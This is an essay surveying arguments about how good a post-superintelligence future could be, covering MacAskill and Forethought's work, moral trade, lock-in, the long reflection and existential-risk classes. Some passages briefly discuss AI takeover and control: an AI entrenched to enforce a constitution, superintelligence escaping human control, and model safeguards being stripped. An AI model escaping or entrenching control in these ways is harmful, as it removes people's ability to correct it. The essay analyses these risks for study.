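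Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest why eutopia may seem close. People often feel that life would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then get it and find plenty of other things to improve. If whole societies do the same, a near-best future is further away than it looks. Dissatisfaction at least prompts people to keep looking for improvements. But nobody in the common-sense utopia misses the people who were never born, and people who can edit their desires could make themselves and their children satisfied with almost anything.

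In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who works for Forethought, concludes that a near-best future requires the right answer to every important moral question. He still gives such a future about a one in ten chance, because people might ask superintelligent machines for the answers and act on them. He doesn't count on this, because people started factory farming without consulting moral philosophers.

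### What a percentage of the best future means

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what it means for one future to have 4% of the value of another. They set the value of near-term extinction at 0 and that of a best feasible future at 1. To value any other future, they compare having it for certain with a gamble between those two. If the certain future is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best feasible future and a 30% chance of extinction, its value is 0.7.

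This makes the claim much more startling. If the common-sense utopia isn't mostly great, a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because eutopia scores at least 0.9 and the gamble is therefore worth at least 0.54. A future that scored 0.04 would be worse than a gamble with a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 95% chance of extinction.

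Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this seems bizarre. They reply that a gamble can be better to hope for but still wrong to choose, for example because it risks other people's lives. This helps with the question of what anyone should do, but less with the question of which prospect is better. Someone who learned that humanity was certain to get the common-sense utopia would probably be delighted, and would not wish for the gamble instead. By their definition, anyone who considers the certain future better than the 60–40 gamble already takes it to have more than half the value of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore need a reason to think that this common reaction is mistaken.

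### Fussy and easygoing views

Their reason is that few plausible moral theories support the reaction. They call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of likely futures would count as mostly great, and fussy if very few would, say less than 1%. In both cases they assume that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best.

On one view, value has no upper limit, and twice the resources, used equally well, do twice as much good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Achieving most of the possible value also requires putting the resources to the best use, or something close to it, and the best use may be far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse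 and MacAskill doubt that he meant it literally. But in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds very different from ours might be capable of much more intense experiences.

This view is fussy, and it also seems fanatical. It implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This is a good reason to think value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point, more galaxies full of happy lives add very little.

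However, a view that limits total value isn't necessarily easygoing. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity contributes only a tiny part of the total. Over that small range, the value curve is almost straight, so in practice the view works as if there were no limit.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how one counts the bad. Suppose good and bad each have a separate limit, and a common-sense utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the limit on good. By the same measure, one star system of misery gets halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation that filled all but one of 10²² star systems with happiness, and the last with misery, would lose half its value. With the world's wealth at $400 trillion, this is like condemning the whole economy because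 someone spent four millionths of a cent on something bad.

Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit does make the view easygoing, since a large civilisation can contain some misery and still come close to the limit. Strangely, though, a future of millions of galaxies in which misery and happiness exactly cancel out would then be worth no more than extinction, but adding a single common-sense utopia around one more star would make that whole future mostly great.

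A reader of the essay proposed avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that gradually levels off, an idea MacAskill traced to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. One more happy world would then barely change the result. MacAskill agreed that this solves the tipping problem, but thought the view had other problems. It would still have to count only the difference humanity makes to the universe. It would also probably favour extinction, because it limits how good the future can be but not how bad, so a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

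This is a strong case that easygoing views have drawbacks, but a weaker case for fussy views, which have drawbacks too, including the 0.001% gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask us to accept one odd result to avoid several others. Someone who feels much surer about that gamble than about balanced galaxies could reasonably prefer an easygoing view.

They also consider only views on which any two futures can be compared, which they admit is a substantial assumption. Someone might think a world of scholars and a world of blissful machines are so different that neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. On that view, there may be no fact about what percentage of the best future's value each world achieves.

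For someone unsure which view is right, the verdict depends on how the views are combined. Suppose a woman divides her confidence equally between three views, and the common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, which sets no limit on value. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia only just counts as mostly great. But this average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider arbitrary. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this method, that discovery should have cut the unlimited view's weight in choices of familiar size to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour methods that give that view more influence, which makes the combined verdict fussy too,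 but they draw no firm conclusion because plausible methods conflict over some gambles.

### What the toy model leaves out

No future in the toy model can be worse than extinction, though some real ones could be. People might spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy or mistreat digital minds in enormous numbers. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two negatives multiply to a positive, and a future that was bad in two ways would count as good.

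Even a small chance of a terrible future could cancel the model's average of about 0.03. If that future were as bad as the best one is good, a 3% chance would be enough. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, tentatively gives bad things like suffering four to ten times the weight of good things like happiness. With those weights, a chance of 0.3% to 0.8% would be enough. He takes such risks seriously but sets them aside because his subject is how to make good futures better. He also expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something bad. That may be true, but anyone deciding whether humanity should spread through space would need to know how much more often.

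The model also treats the factors as independent. A society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably reason better than most about population and wellbeing too. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the results would look quite different:

| | Five independent factors | Five factors that always match |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Value of the middle future | 0.01 | 0.03 |
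| Value at the 75th percentile | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Share of futures that are mostly great | 0.6% | 13% |

Real societies presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. MacAskill makes the same point in a later essay of the series, noting that stronger links between the factors could greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor on average. But even in the right-hand column, about seven in eight futures fall short of being mostly great.

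The range of the factors matters even more. If each one fell between 0.8 and 1, the average product would be about 0.59, and most futures would be mostly great. The low scores in the toy model come from assuming that a society is as likely to get 0.1 on an important question as 0.9. The four choices give some support to that assumption, because the popular answer to each is almost completely wrong on some reasonable view. But they are only examples of what could go wrong, so they don't show how often it would.

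It is also doubtful that the total value of a future comes from multiplying together everything good about it. On the total view, the number of people does multiply with the quality of their lives, because a billion lives worth nothing add up to nothing. But diversity seems different. If it multiplied too, a future of identical people that scored 0 for diversity would be no better than extinction, however happy they were. Few people would accept that. They are more likely to think that sameness makes a world less valuable than that it cancels everything else good about it.

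Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about the percentages, a low percentage can be misleading. Tremlett (2026) acknowledges in *Better Futures Highlight Week* that measuring futures against the best possible one can make the others sound barren. A future with one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value might still be far better than the present, and its joy and discovery would be real. A woman who lives a long and happy life in the common-sense utopia is no worse off because a distant galaxy is empty. She has more reason to be troubled if she owns a thousand conscious programs, because their lives could also have gone better.

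Evan Williams's advice doesn't depend on any of these percentages. A society that can't tell which of its practices is catastrophic can still treat moral inquiry as urgent, and it can save resources and stay flexible to change quickly once it finds out. That would help the people of the common-sense utopia only if they hadn't already given the galaxies away.

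## Whose wishes count, and whether they can be revised

Saying that "we" might give the galaxies away, or get what we wish for, treats humanity as one person with one wish. This does little harm when nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as an end to childhood leukaemia, but people want very different things from an empty galaxy.

Suppose a third of people would most like to leave the galaxy wild, with filling it with flourishing people as their second choice and filling it with blissful computers as their last. Another third rank people first, computers second and wilderness last. The rest rank computers first, wilderness second and people last. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer wilderness to people, two-thirds prefer people to computers, and two-thirds prefer computers to wilderness. The Marquis de Condorcet described majorities like these in 1785. Whichever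 option is chosen, most people would have preferred one of the others, and if they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner.

These people have no common wish for a machine or a government to grant. Somebody would first have to choose how to combine their wishes into one, and that choice could matter more than any single wish.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

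*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent machine work out what people would want if they knew more. In its simplest example, which involves only one person, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. A helpful machine would follow his volition.

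For humanity as a whole, the machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The wish to be better people could cancel some present wishes. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts others. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, the machine would leave this wish out. It would also have to predict how people would influence one another, because nobody's values develop in isolation.

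Agreement between these predicted wishes depends on how strong and clear they are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The machine should also need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The machine should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, but it shouldn't urge us to fill our lives with it.

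Where people's wishes diverge, or the machine can't predict them, it leaves the options open for people to decide. If it finds too little agreement to act on, it should shut down safely. This caution is sensible but not neutral. If the three groups still disagreed about the galaxy after all that reflection, the machine would leave it alone, and the people who wanted wilderness would get their wish for as long as the disagreement lasted.

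Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules two days after writing them. He decided that he had described a pleasant place to live when he needed a starting point. He thought the first machine's task was to work out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be another machine, a constitution, or neither. Rules that demanded compromise from the start could make a bad first design too hard to remove.

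One of Yudkowsky's main reasons for including everyone came from asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. He wouldn't want them to write in their own principles, so he thought he shouldn't write in his. He also objected to granting each person's wishes separately. He called that a one-way hatch, because a system that serves only individuals could not choose anything else, while a collective process could later decide to leave individuals alone. An individual system might also serve babies badly, since nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming a human adult.

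He worried that perhaps only 20% of people really care about kindness, and that the other 80% might approve a rule letting anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm that 80%. A bill of rights could forbid this, but he expected that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. But a judge from 1800, shown the America of 2000, might have vetoed it out of disgust at interracial marriage. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

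The 80% are the hardest problem, because the proposal has no standard beyond what people would want on reflection. If they would want something cruel, the machine would have no basis for rejecting it. Yudkowsky was betting that most people, given the chance to grow up, would be kind and agree about a good deal.

### Whether reflection brings people together

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives reasons to doubt the second half of that bet. People already agree about a lot, but they have done very little moral reflection, and more of it may drive them apart. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation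 against it after a long campaign by the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Past moral progress is encouraging, but much of it depended on victims who could protest, strike and argue. Chickens can't do these things, nor can people who will never exist or digital minds designed to enjoy serving.

Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning that cause many moral disagreements. But people would choose their own advisers, and politicians today want advisers who help them pursue their aims, not ones who tell them their aims are wrong. Many people may also not want to act on the results of endless reflection. A man buying his wife a birthday present might suspect that after a million years of thought he would care no more about her than about a stranger. He would probably still buy the present, and it is hard to say he would be making a mistake.

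Forethought's main argument is a dilemma:

1. Suppose there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. They would probably strike most people as strange, so people might learn them and not act on them. If believing them is bound to change what people do, people might prefer not to find out.
2. Suppose there are no such truths. Each person's reflection then starts from their own values and follows their own idea of how to reflect, so there is little reason to expect everyone to end up in the same place.
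3. Either way, most people are unlikely to end up pursuing the same correct values.

Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best. Without any truth to guide them, they would be extremely unlikely to choose the same ones.

The dilemma is more convincing about exact agreement than about rough agreement. Human beings have similar brains and needs, so many of them might converge on a broad range of good futures. That would be enough if a wide range of futures comes close to the best, but not if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that only a narrow range does.

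Wealth may not make up for the lack of agreement, because rich people may still spend little on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. In a richer future, selfish wishes could also have no natural limit. Someone with a thousand happy copies of himself might want two thousand, and so never reach the point at which, in theory, people have everything they want for themselves and spend the rest on others.

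### Trade between moral views

People who never agree may still be able to trade. Ord, in *Moral Trade*, describes exchanges after which both sides think the world is better, or that they have better met their moral obligations. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, he might start recycling in return for her promise to stop littering. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values may both expect to do better this way than by fighting until one takes everything.

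The gains could be very large where people value different things in different places. Suppose humanity can reach 100 galaxies, including the Milky Way. Nine-tenths of people are homesteaders, who want ordinary human life to flourish close to home. To them the Milky Way is worth 90 points, and the other 99 galaxies are worth 10 points altogether. The remaining tenth are expanders, who want as many happy lives as possible and don't mind where, so each galaxy is worth one point to them. Neither group sees any value in what the other would do with a galaxy. The numbers are invented, but the case follows one in *Convergence and Compromise*:

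| | Homesteaders' score | Expanders' score |
|---|---|---|
| No trade: each group keeps its share of every galaxy | 90 | 10 |
| Homesteaders take the Milky Way and 10 others | 91 | 89 |
| Homesteaders take the Milky Way and 88 others | 99 | 11 |

Both trades leave both groups better off, and the one in the middle row gives the expanders, a tenth of humanity, 89% of everything they could want. But the expanders aren't guaranteed that deal. The homesteaders are already at 90%, so they can hold out for the trade in the bottom row.

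Trade achieves much less when two groups want the same things for incompatible purposes. If Annie and Bob both want every galaxy for worship, but of different gods, neither can offer the other anything without giving up something they value highly. Either could bargain more easily with Claudia, who mainly cares about nature. Sometimes one use can serve two views, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom build a society that is both blissful and wise. This works only if neither group insists on the most efficient way of producing what it values.

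Advanced technology would make bargaining easier, because machines could search for good deals and enforce unbreakable contracts. It would also make threats more credible. In the middle row, the homesteaders keep ten distant galaxies that are together worth only about one point to them. Suppose the expanders hate suffering so much that they lose ten points for each galaxy filled with misery. A ruthless faction of homesteaders could threaten to fill five of these galaxies with misery unless the expanders handed over 44 of their own. The expanders' score would fall from 89 to 45 if they gave in, and to 39 if they refused and the faction carried out its threat. The homesteaders would lose only about half a point by carrying it out. If the faction filled all ten galaxies with misery, the expanders' score would fall to −11, which they would consider worse than extinction.

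The expanders could protect themselves by never giving in to threats, but only if the faction believed they never would. Forethought admits it hasn't looked far into the problem, and notes that people write little about it in public because learning about threats can make threats more likely. It isn't clear that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

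If society can prevent threats, trade should lead to a mostly-great future on nearly every view that sets a limit on value, but probably not on views that set no limit. If people carry out even a modest number of threats, the outlook is good only on views that limit value, subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, and don't give the bad much extra weight. MacAskill had earlier estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

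All of this assumes many people still have something to trade. If a small group controls everything, most moral views will have nobody to bargain for them.

### How an early choice could last

Lock-in is a state in which people can no longer reverse a choice about values or institutions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers a looser concept than lock-in, because the effect is much the same whether rulers can't change course or never choose to. He thinks choices made this century could last as long as civilisation does, and describes several ways this might happen.

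A dominant country could train an AI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, then put it in charge of the police and the army. Copies kept in several places would protect the AI from destruction. To keep it from changing over time, the country could periodically reload the original and have it check its successors. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

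Death has always limited how long rulers can hold power, but medicine or copying minds might remove that limit. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. An immortal Stalin might change over thousands of years, but he could prevent this by editing his mind to fix his loyalties. Ordinary people might do the same out of religious faith, or because their neighbours expected it. They could also design their children to share their views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because old scientists die and new ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, parents who chose their children's values could end it.

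Technology would also remove many of the surprises that have brought down governments. At technological maturity, no new inventions would upset the balance of power, and machines would predict most floods, epidemics and revolts. The first people to settle space might never lose what they claimed. They could start early, because sending small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

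Later people may be unable to reverse early choices, even though the effects of almost all such choices have faded so far. Empires whose rulers expected them to last for ever have vanished. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Past societies kept changing because rulers died, children disagreed with their parents, inventions surprised everyone and rivals invaded. If technology removes these causes, history is a poor guide to whether later people could change course.

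He adds that nobody would need the power to rule for ever at the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use them to become secure for another twenty, and then for another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes. If the risk is 10% at each stage, the government has only about a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or 10,230 years, and it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% but halves at each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill's mechanisms suggest that the risk would fall, but a single risk that the government couldn't reduce, such as a mistake in the AI's original instructions, would stop the total from falling towards zero.

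So later people may be able to change course, but it isn't safe to count on it. MacAskill himself expects this century to remove only about a third of the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ. He also points out that lock-in tempts even decent people. A democrat may think it reckless to leave a fascist future possible, as a fascist will about a democratic one.

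### Ways of keeping the choice open

Several proposals try to leave people room to change their minds. Robert Nozick wanted many voluntary communities to live side by side. The philosopher Karl Popper and the futurist Kevin Kelly favoured improving the present step by step, without a plan for society's final form. Ord and MacAskill have promoted a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time deciding what to aim for. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposed a more general idea called viatopia.

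| | Who decides | What stays reversible | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Each adult, by joining or leaving a community | Membership, but not the framework | Some beings can't leave, or never want to because of how others made them |
| Protopia and piecemeal reform | Whoever governs at the time | Each reform, if it is small enough | Small steps add up to something nobody chose |
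| Long reflection | Humanity as a whole, after long debate | The largest choices, until the debate ends | Stopping everyone from acting early takes too much power |
| Viatopia | Not yet specified | As many futures as possible | People disagree about what would improve their judgement |

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick doubted that any one kind of life could be best for both Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. His framework would therefore let people found whatever communities they liked, even strict or illiberal ones, so long as members could leave and no community imposed its vision on another. MacAskill has defended a similar idea, hoping that free choice would let the best societies prevail over time.

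This is an attractive answer to Condorcet's puzzle, because the three groups don't need a joint ranking if each can have its own galaxy. It is much weaker at protecting anyone who can't leave. Nozick saw that children would be a problem, since they have to know about other ways of life before they can choose one. A digital mind designed to love its owner would never ask to leave. Somebody would also have to divide up the galaxies and police the borders, and no one could opt out of those decisions.

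Popper thought reformers should tackle the most urgent evils with changes small enough for people to notice mistakes and undo them. Kelly calls a society that keeps getting slightly better a "protopia". MacAskill thinks this gradual approach is good advice in ordinary times, but that it won't help enough if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. Governments could speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions. Both respond to an urgent problem, so urgency alone doesn't settle which they should choose.

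Small steps can also add up to an irreversible change. If medicine added ten years to people's lives every decade, each advance would be welcome, and none would look like a decision to abolish death. Nobody would want to undo these advances afterwards, because that would mean taking treatment away from people who needed it to live.

The long reflection would deliberately postpone the largest choices. The Global Priorities Institute, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), says it might last tens of thousands of years and come before any decision to spread to the stars. Robin Hanson considers this a spectacularly bad idea. He argues that ordinary small choices add up within decades to changes that would be far too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. People might also come to prefer a static world of debate,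 and if any small group could veto ending the reflection, it might never end.

Ord called this kind of criticism a straw man in a discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay about human flaws that more thinking time alone wouldn't fix. He said he would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. He also said the debate would need no formal structure, just as moral progress over the last three thousand years had none.

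This answers Hanson's fear of a frozen society, but not his point about enforcement. Ord wants the reflection to come before superintelligence and ideally to last thousands of years. Throughout, something would have to stop every country and company from building superintelligence. Felix Stocker raises a related difficulty in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, and creating one is the sort of momentous choice that people were supposed to reflect on first.

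*The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that humans are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and overconfident, so their reflection could go wrong from the start. Ord mostly agrees and sees fixing these flaws as part of the process.

Viatopia, from the Latin for "by way of", is a society well placed to reach a near-best future without fixing in advance what that would be. MacAskill compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do. Almost any plan would go better with wealth, knowledge, peace and a low risk of catastrophe. He would also want society to keep its options open, reflect more on its values, hold debates that better arguments tend to win, and be stable enough to protect all this. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take, but it needn't last long if superintelligent machines can do much of the thinking.

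MacAskill's exact definition is less cautious than the comparison suggests. A society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 45% chance of extinction and a 55% chance of a future 95% as good as the best would qualify, at about 52%, though few people would call it well placed. For views on which value can't be measured this way, he instead requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which seems closer to what he wants.

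David Mathers objected to the essay by asking why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The education analogy partly answers this, since it is easier to see that knowledge is useful than to foresee its uses, but it doesn't help with the debates. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and doubted that most of them can reflect well on their values. A society would already need to know which arguments are better in order to arrange its debates so that those arguments win. Mathers also noticed that the essay omits concentrated power, which *Convergence and Compromise* treats as a major danger.

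Tristan Katz worried that a positive vision of life after superintelligence could distract from the case for delaying it. Another commenter, Simon, thought that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, might be enough for viatopia. Ord answered that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which could be true while billions of people are still poor. Simon agreed that redistribution would also be needed.

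One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we", writing that if "we" could hold a useful discussion about where to go, we would have done it by now. Another suggested staying in viatopia permanently, so that people never treated any answer as final. Humanity might lose little by waiting, since Ord calculates that it could delay for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable part of its future. But this works only if everybody waits. A group that left early could claim most of the reachable stars while everyone else was still deliberating.

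## How these dangers compare with catastrophic failure

Vinge wrote that the kindest future he could imagine was, from one angle, "a lot like the worst-case scenario" from earlier in the same essay. In the worst case, human-level minds are components of larger machines, and in the best case, minds copy and merge pieces of themselves. At first glance, both worlds might seem to contain large minds made of smaller ones, some of them hardly aware of themselves. Apart from the unaltered humans whom the best case leaves in peace, neither world contains anyone like a person today, with a single set of memories and a private point of view.

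The visitor would also need to ask how the minds got there. Suppose a translator joins a larger mind for a year, and part of her does nothing but translate. A company copies another translator's mind, cuts away everything except her skill with languages, and runs what is left. The two fragments may be identical for the moment, but the first translator agreed to this, can leave, and will take home what she has learned, while the second never had a choice and her copy no longer has the parts of a mind it would need to complain.

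Suffering is a less reliable way to tell the best case from the worst. Vinge doesn't say that the components suffer, and a mind built to love one task may be content. Whether people consented and whether they can leave are better tests, but both become less useful over time. After ten thousand years of merging, perhaps nobody remembers agreeing to it, and leaving would mean returning to a life that nobody wants. The best case could move gradually towards the worst without any single event that somebody should have stopped.

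### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

In his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, according to whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens then. Several of the futures that writers have offered as utopias, or as warnings about them, fit into his scheme:

| Class | What happens | A possible example |
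|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | The first possibility Vinge considered |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Stent's golden age, if progress never resumes |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that nobody can repair | Vinge's human-level components |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them | Caroline's decision to undo her world |

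Vinge's best case, in which minds merge, is harder to classify. He believed that knowledge, memory and thought could survive, so the merger is not a catastrophe if those are all that matter, but it could be a flawed realisation if separate persons matter, however happy the merged minds are.

The common-sense utopia raises the same difficulty. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts a future as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A utopia worth 4% of the best feasible future therefore counts as survival. But if value has no upper limit, a perfect society permanently confined to the Milky Way would count as a failure to survive, just as extinction would. Hardly anyone would call a galaxy of happy people a catastrophe. Most people fear losing what they have, whereas this definition also counts what humanity never gains.

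### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill uses two quantities to compare the two kinds of danger. S is the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. F is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. A catastrophe counts as zero, so the expected value of the future is S × F. Making survival certain would raise this to F, a gain of (1 − S) × F. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to S, a gain of S × (1 − F).

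MacAskill's example uses a survival chance of 80% and a surviving future worth 10% of the best, which he says is close to his own view. Fixing F then gains 0.72 and fixing S gains 0.02, so the first problem is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. Other starting points give very different answers. The first row below reverses the usual assumptions, and the others use figures from MacAskill and Forethought:

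| S | F | Gain from fixing F | Gain from fixing S | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 9,801 |

The ratio is above one when S is greater than F and below one when S is smaller. Someone who thinks humanity will probably die out, but would do very well if it survived, therefore has no reason to be persuaded by the figure of 36. The formula also assumes that F is positive, because if the average future in which humanity survives were worse than nothing, survival would be worse than extinction.

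Even on MacAskill's figures, the formula doesn't show that boredom or the loss of purpose matters much. Suppose everyone in the future lost a tenth of their wellbeing because nobody needed them, and the value of the future fell in proportion. F would drop from 0.10 to 0.09, which would reduce expected value by 0.008. Threats to survival reduce it by 0.02, so deep redundancy would matter less than half as much. Most of the 0.72 loss comes from people who never exist and resources that could have done more good. A reader who thinks an empty galaxy is no loss might put F at 0.7, and the ratio would fall to about 1.7.

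Forethought argues that preventing a catastrophe is also worth less than S × F suggests, because worlds that need rescuing are probably doing badly in other ways too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% if it survives, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the future is worth 10%, as in MacAskill's example. But anyone who learns that they have averted a catastrophe should be 95% sure they live in the badly run world. The future they saved is therefore worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% average across both worlds.

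Danger and value could also be linked in the opposite way. If software can get far more out of each computer than it does now, AI may become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation could do more good with the same machines. Forethought thinks the first effect is probably stronger, though it calls this debatable.

None of this shows that anyone can do much to improve flourishing. MacAskill calls that the best argument against his view, and because of it he doesn't rank flourishing above survival. In his example, closing 1% of the gap in survival does as much good as closing about 0.03% of the gap in flourishing. His case therefore fails if closing a given share of the gap is more than 36 times as hard for flourishing as for survival.

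These dangers could be harder to reduce than catastrophic ones. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and one company can pay for research on controlling AI. But rules about digital minds or the ownership of space need agreement among many governments, and people with something to lose may resist them. Forethought also admits that this work may take years to produce results, and that superintelligence may arrive first.

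On the other hand, far fewer people are working to make the future flourish than to make sure we survive. The US government usually values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that measure, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Nobody would pay anything like that to improve the use of distant galaxies. Forethought guesses that flourishing gets between a tenth and a hundredth of the attention that survival does, which makes easy early progress more likely. But the same indifference would make it harder to persuade anyone to act on the findings.

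### A wonderful future, if there is one

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, start from nearly the opposite figures. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they mostly don't fear a bleak future for humanity. They expect, though not with certainty, that the future will be wonderful for everyone if people avoid wiping themselves out. They think superintelligence is a special case because it could plan, escape and build still more powerful technology. They want humanity to stop developing it now, and believe that with a lot more time people could learn to build it safely.

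The hope that an AI will happen to treat humans well has been compared to a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone can invent a story that ends that way, but on this view such a specific outcome won't happen unless whatever controls the future aims for it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say something similar about a near-best future, even with humans in control. Both sides agree that a narrow target has to be aimed for, but they disagree about how well people aim. They may disagree less than it seems from the numbers, because a future can be wonderful for everyone in it and still be only a tenth as good as it could have been. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what share of the best feasible future they expect. Someone who thinks the common-sense utopia would be good enough can accept MacAskill's estimates and still put survival first.

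Nielsen (2024) doubts that the benefits of science and technology can be separated from the risk of catastrophe. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* describes a fear that the genie of science and technology will grant humanity many mostly wonderful wishes and then the traditional deadly last one. This could happen even if every wish is granted as intended. Each gain in understanding gives ordinary people and small groups more power to help and to harm, until somebody may discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap way for a few people to do catastrophic damage.

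Nielsen doesn't prove that such recipes exist, and says people's opinions about this depend heavily on their training. He observes that the Hiroshima bomb would once have seemed absurd. Someone who knew no nuclear physics would hardly believe that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives an example of the same knowledge creating both a benefit and a threat. Gene therapies often use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, and they work better if the patient's immune system doesn't attack the virus. A model that could design such viruses would help cure inherited diseases, but it could also help someone design a pandemic virus. Safeguards inside the model may not last, because others can remove them or build a model without them. Nielsen compares these safeguards to making matches safe,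 whereas societies mostly deal with fire by making everything else safer, through building materials, alarms and inspections. In the United States, this costs over $300 billion a year.

If Nielsen is right, a civilisation has to keep making itself safe for as long as it keeps learning, and so would any superhuman minds that replaced us. At a constant risk of 1% a century, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. MacAskill's formula covers survival only in this century, and Forethought treats later survival as a fixed chance that nobody can change. This doesn't affect the ratio of 36, but it ignores that later generations will need wisdom and good institutions to survive, which may be one of the best reasons to care about both.

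### Survive first, decide later

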